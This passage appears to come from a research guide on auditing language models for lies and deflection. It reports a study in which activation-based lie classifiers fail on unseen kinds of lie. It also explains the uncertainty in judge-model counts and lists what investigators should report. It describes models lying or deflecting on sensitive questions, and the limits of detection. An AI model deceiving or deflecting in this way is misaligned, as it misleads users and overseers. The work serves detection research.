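Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model helps with detecting its lies. They trained small classifiers to distinguish lies from honest replies in four models told either to deceive or to be truthful. They varied the number of example transcripts, the size of the classifier and how much of the model it could read.

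With only the text of the reply, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding activations from one layer near the output raised it by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the classifier 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

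These gains mostly did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on the others. In one kind that resembles deflection, the model chooses a different answer when a user's intentions seem harmful than it does under neutral conditions. On these lies, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. An investigator with access to activations therefore also needs training examples that resemble the suspected deflection. Goyal and colleagues did not test how much retraining the model or seeing its training data would help.

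### One answer or a general tendency

In the worked case, the gap between sensitive questions and controls is good evidence that the model tends to treat sensitive subjects differently. But about four fifths of its false answers on those subjects are honest errors, so the tendency doesn't show that any particular answer is a deflection. One well-established deflection also doesn't show how often the model deflects. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about MASK, an honesty benchmark that its creators present as a measure of a model's general tendency to lie rather than as a way to label individual answers.

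Measuring a tendency may also require more questions rather than deeper access to the model. Goyal and colleagues estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries usually reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They used very small classifiers, but comparing a model's error rates on sensitive and control questions is a similar problem.

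Correcting a judge model's count for its mistakes adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the new answers and the human-labelled answers used to calibrate the judge. For example, the earlier estimate that 25% of answers were evasive came from Gemini 2.5 Flash's flagged rate of 50%. If that 50% came from 1,000 new answers, their uncertainty alone would give an interval of about 19% to 30% for the estimate. Adding the uncertainty from Frank's 96 calibration answers would widen it to about 9% to 40%.

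### What to report

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the tests and challenge the conclusion. An investigator should report:

- the exact questions, how they chose them, and the version of the model they tested, including any filters
- the belief test, with its wordings, number of samples and rule for passing
- the controls, with evidence that they are as difficult as the sensitive questions
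- each test's hit rate and false-positive rate, the kind of answers behind those rates, and any judge or questions that the tests share
- the base rate, and how the result changes under other plausible base rates
- the other causes that the evidence does not exclude

No verdict is justified if the model never gives the true answer and its activations don't identify it, if nobody has measured the tests' error rates on similar answers, or if different plausible base rates lead to different conclusions.

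The investigator should decide in advance how probable an explanation must be to count as a verdict. If they required 90% in the worked case, they would return no verdict on the answer about Liu, because the probability of deflection could be as low as 84%. They could still report that deflection is the most likely explanation and that a slip remains possible.
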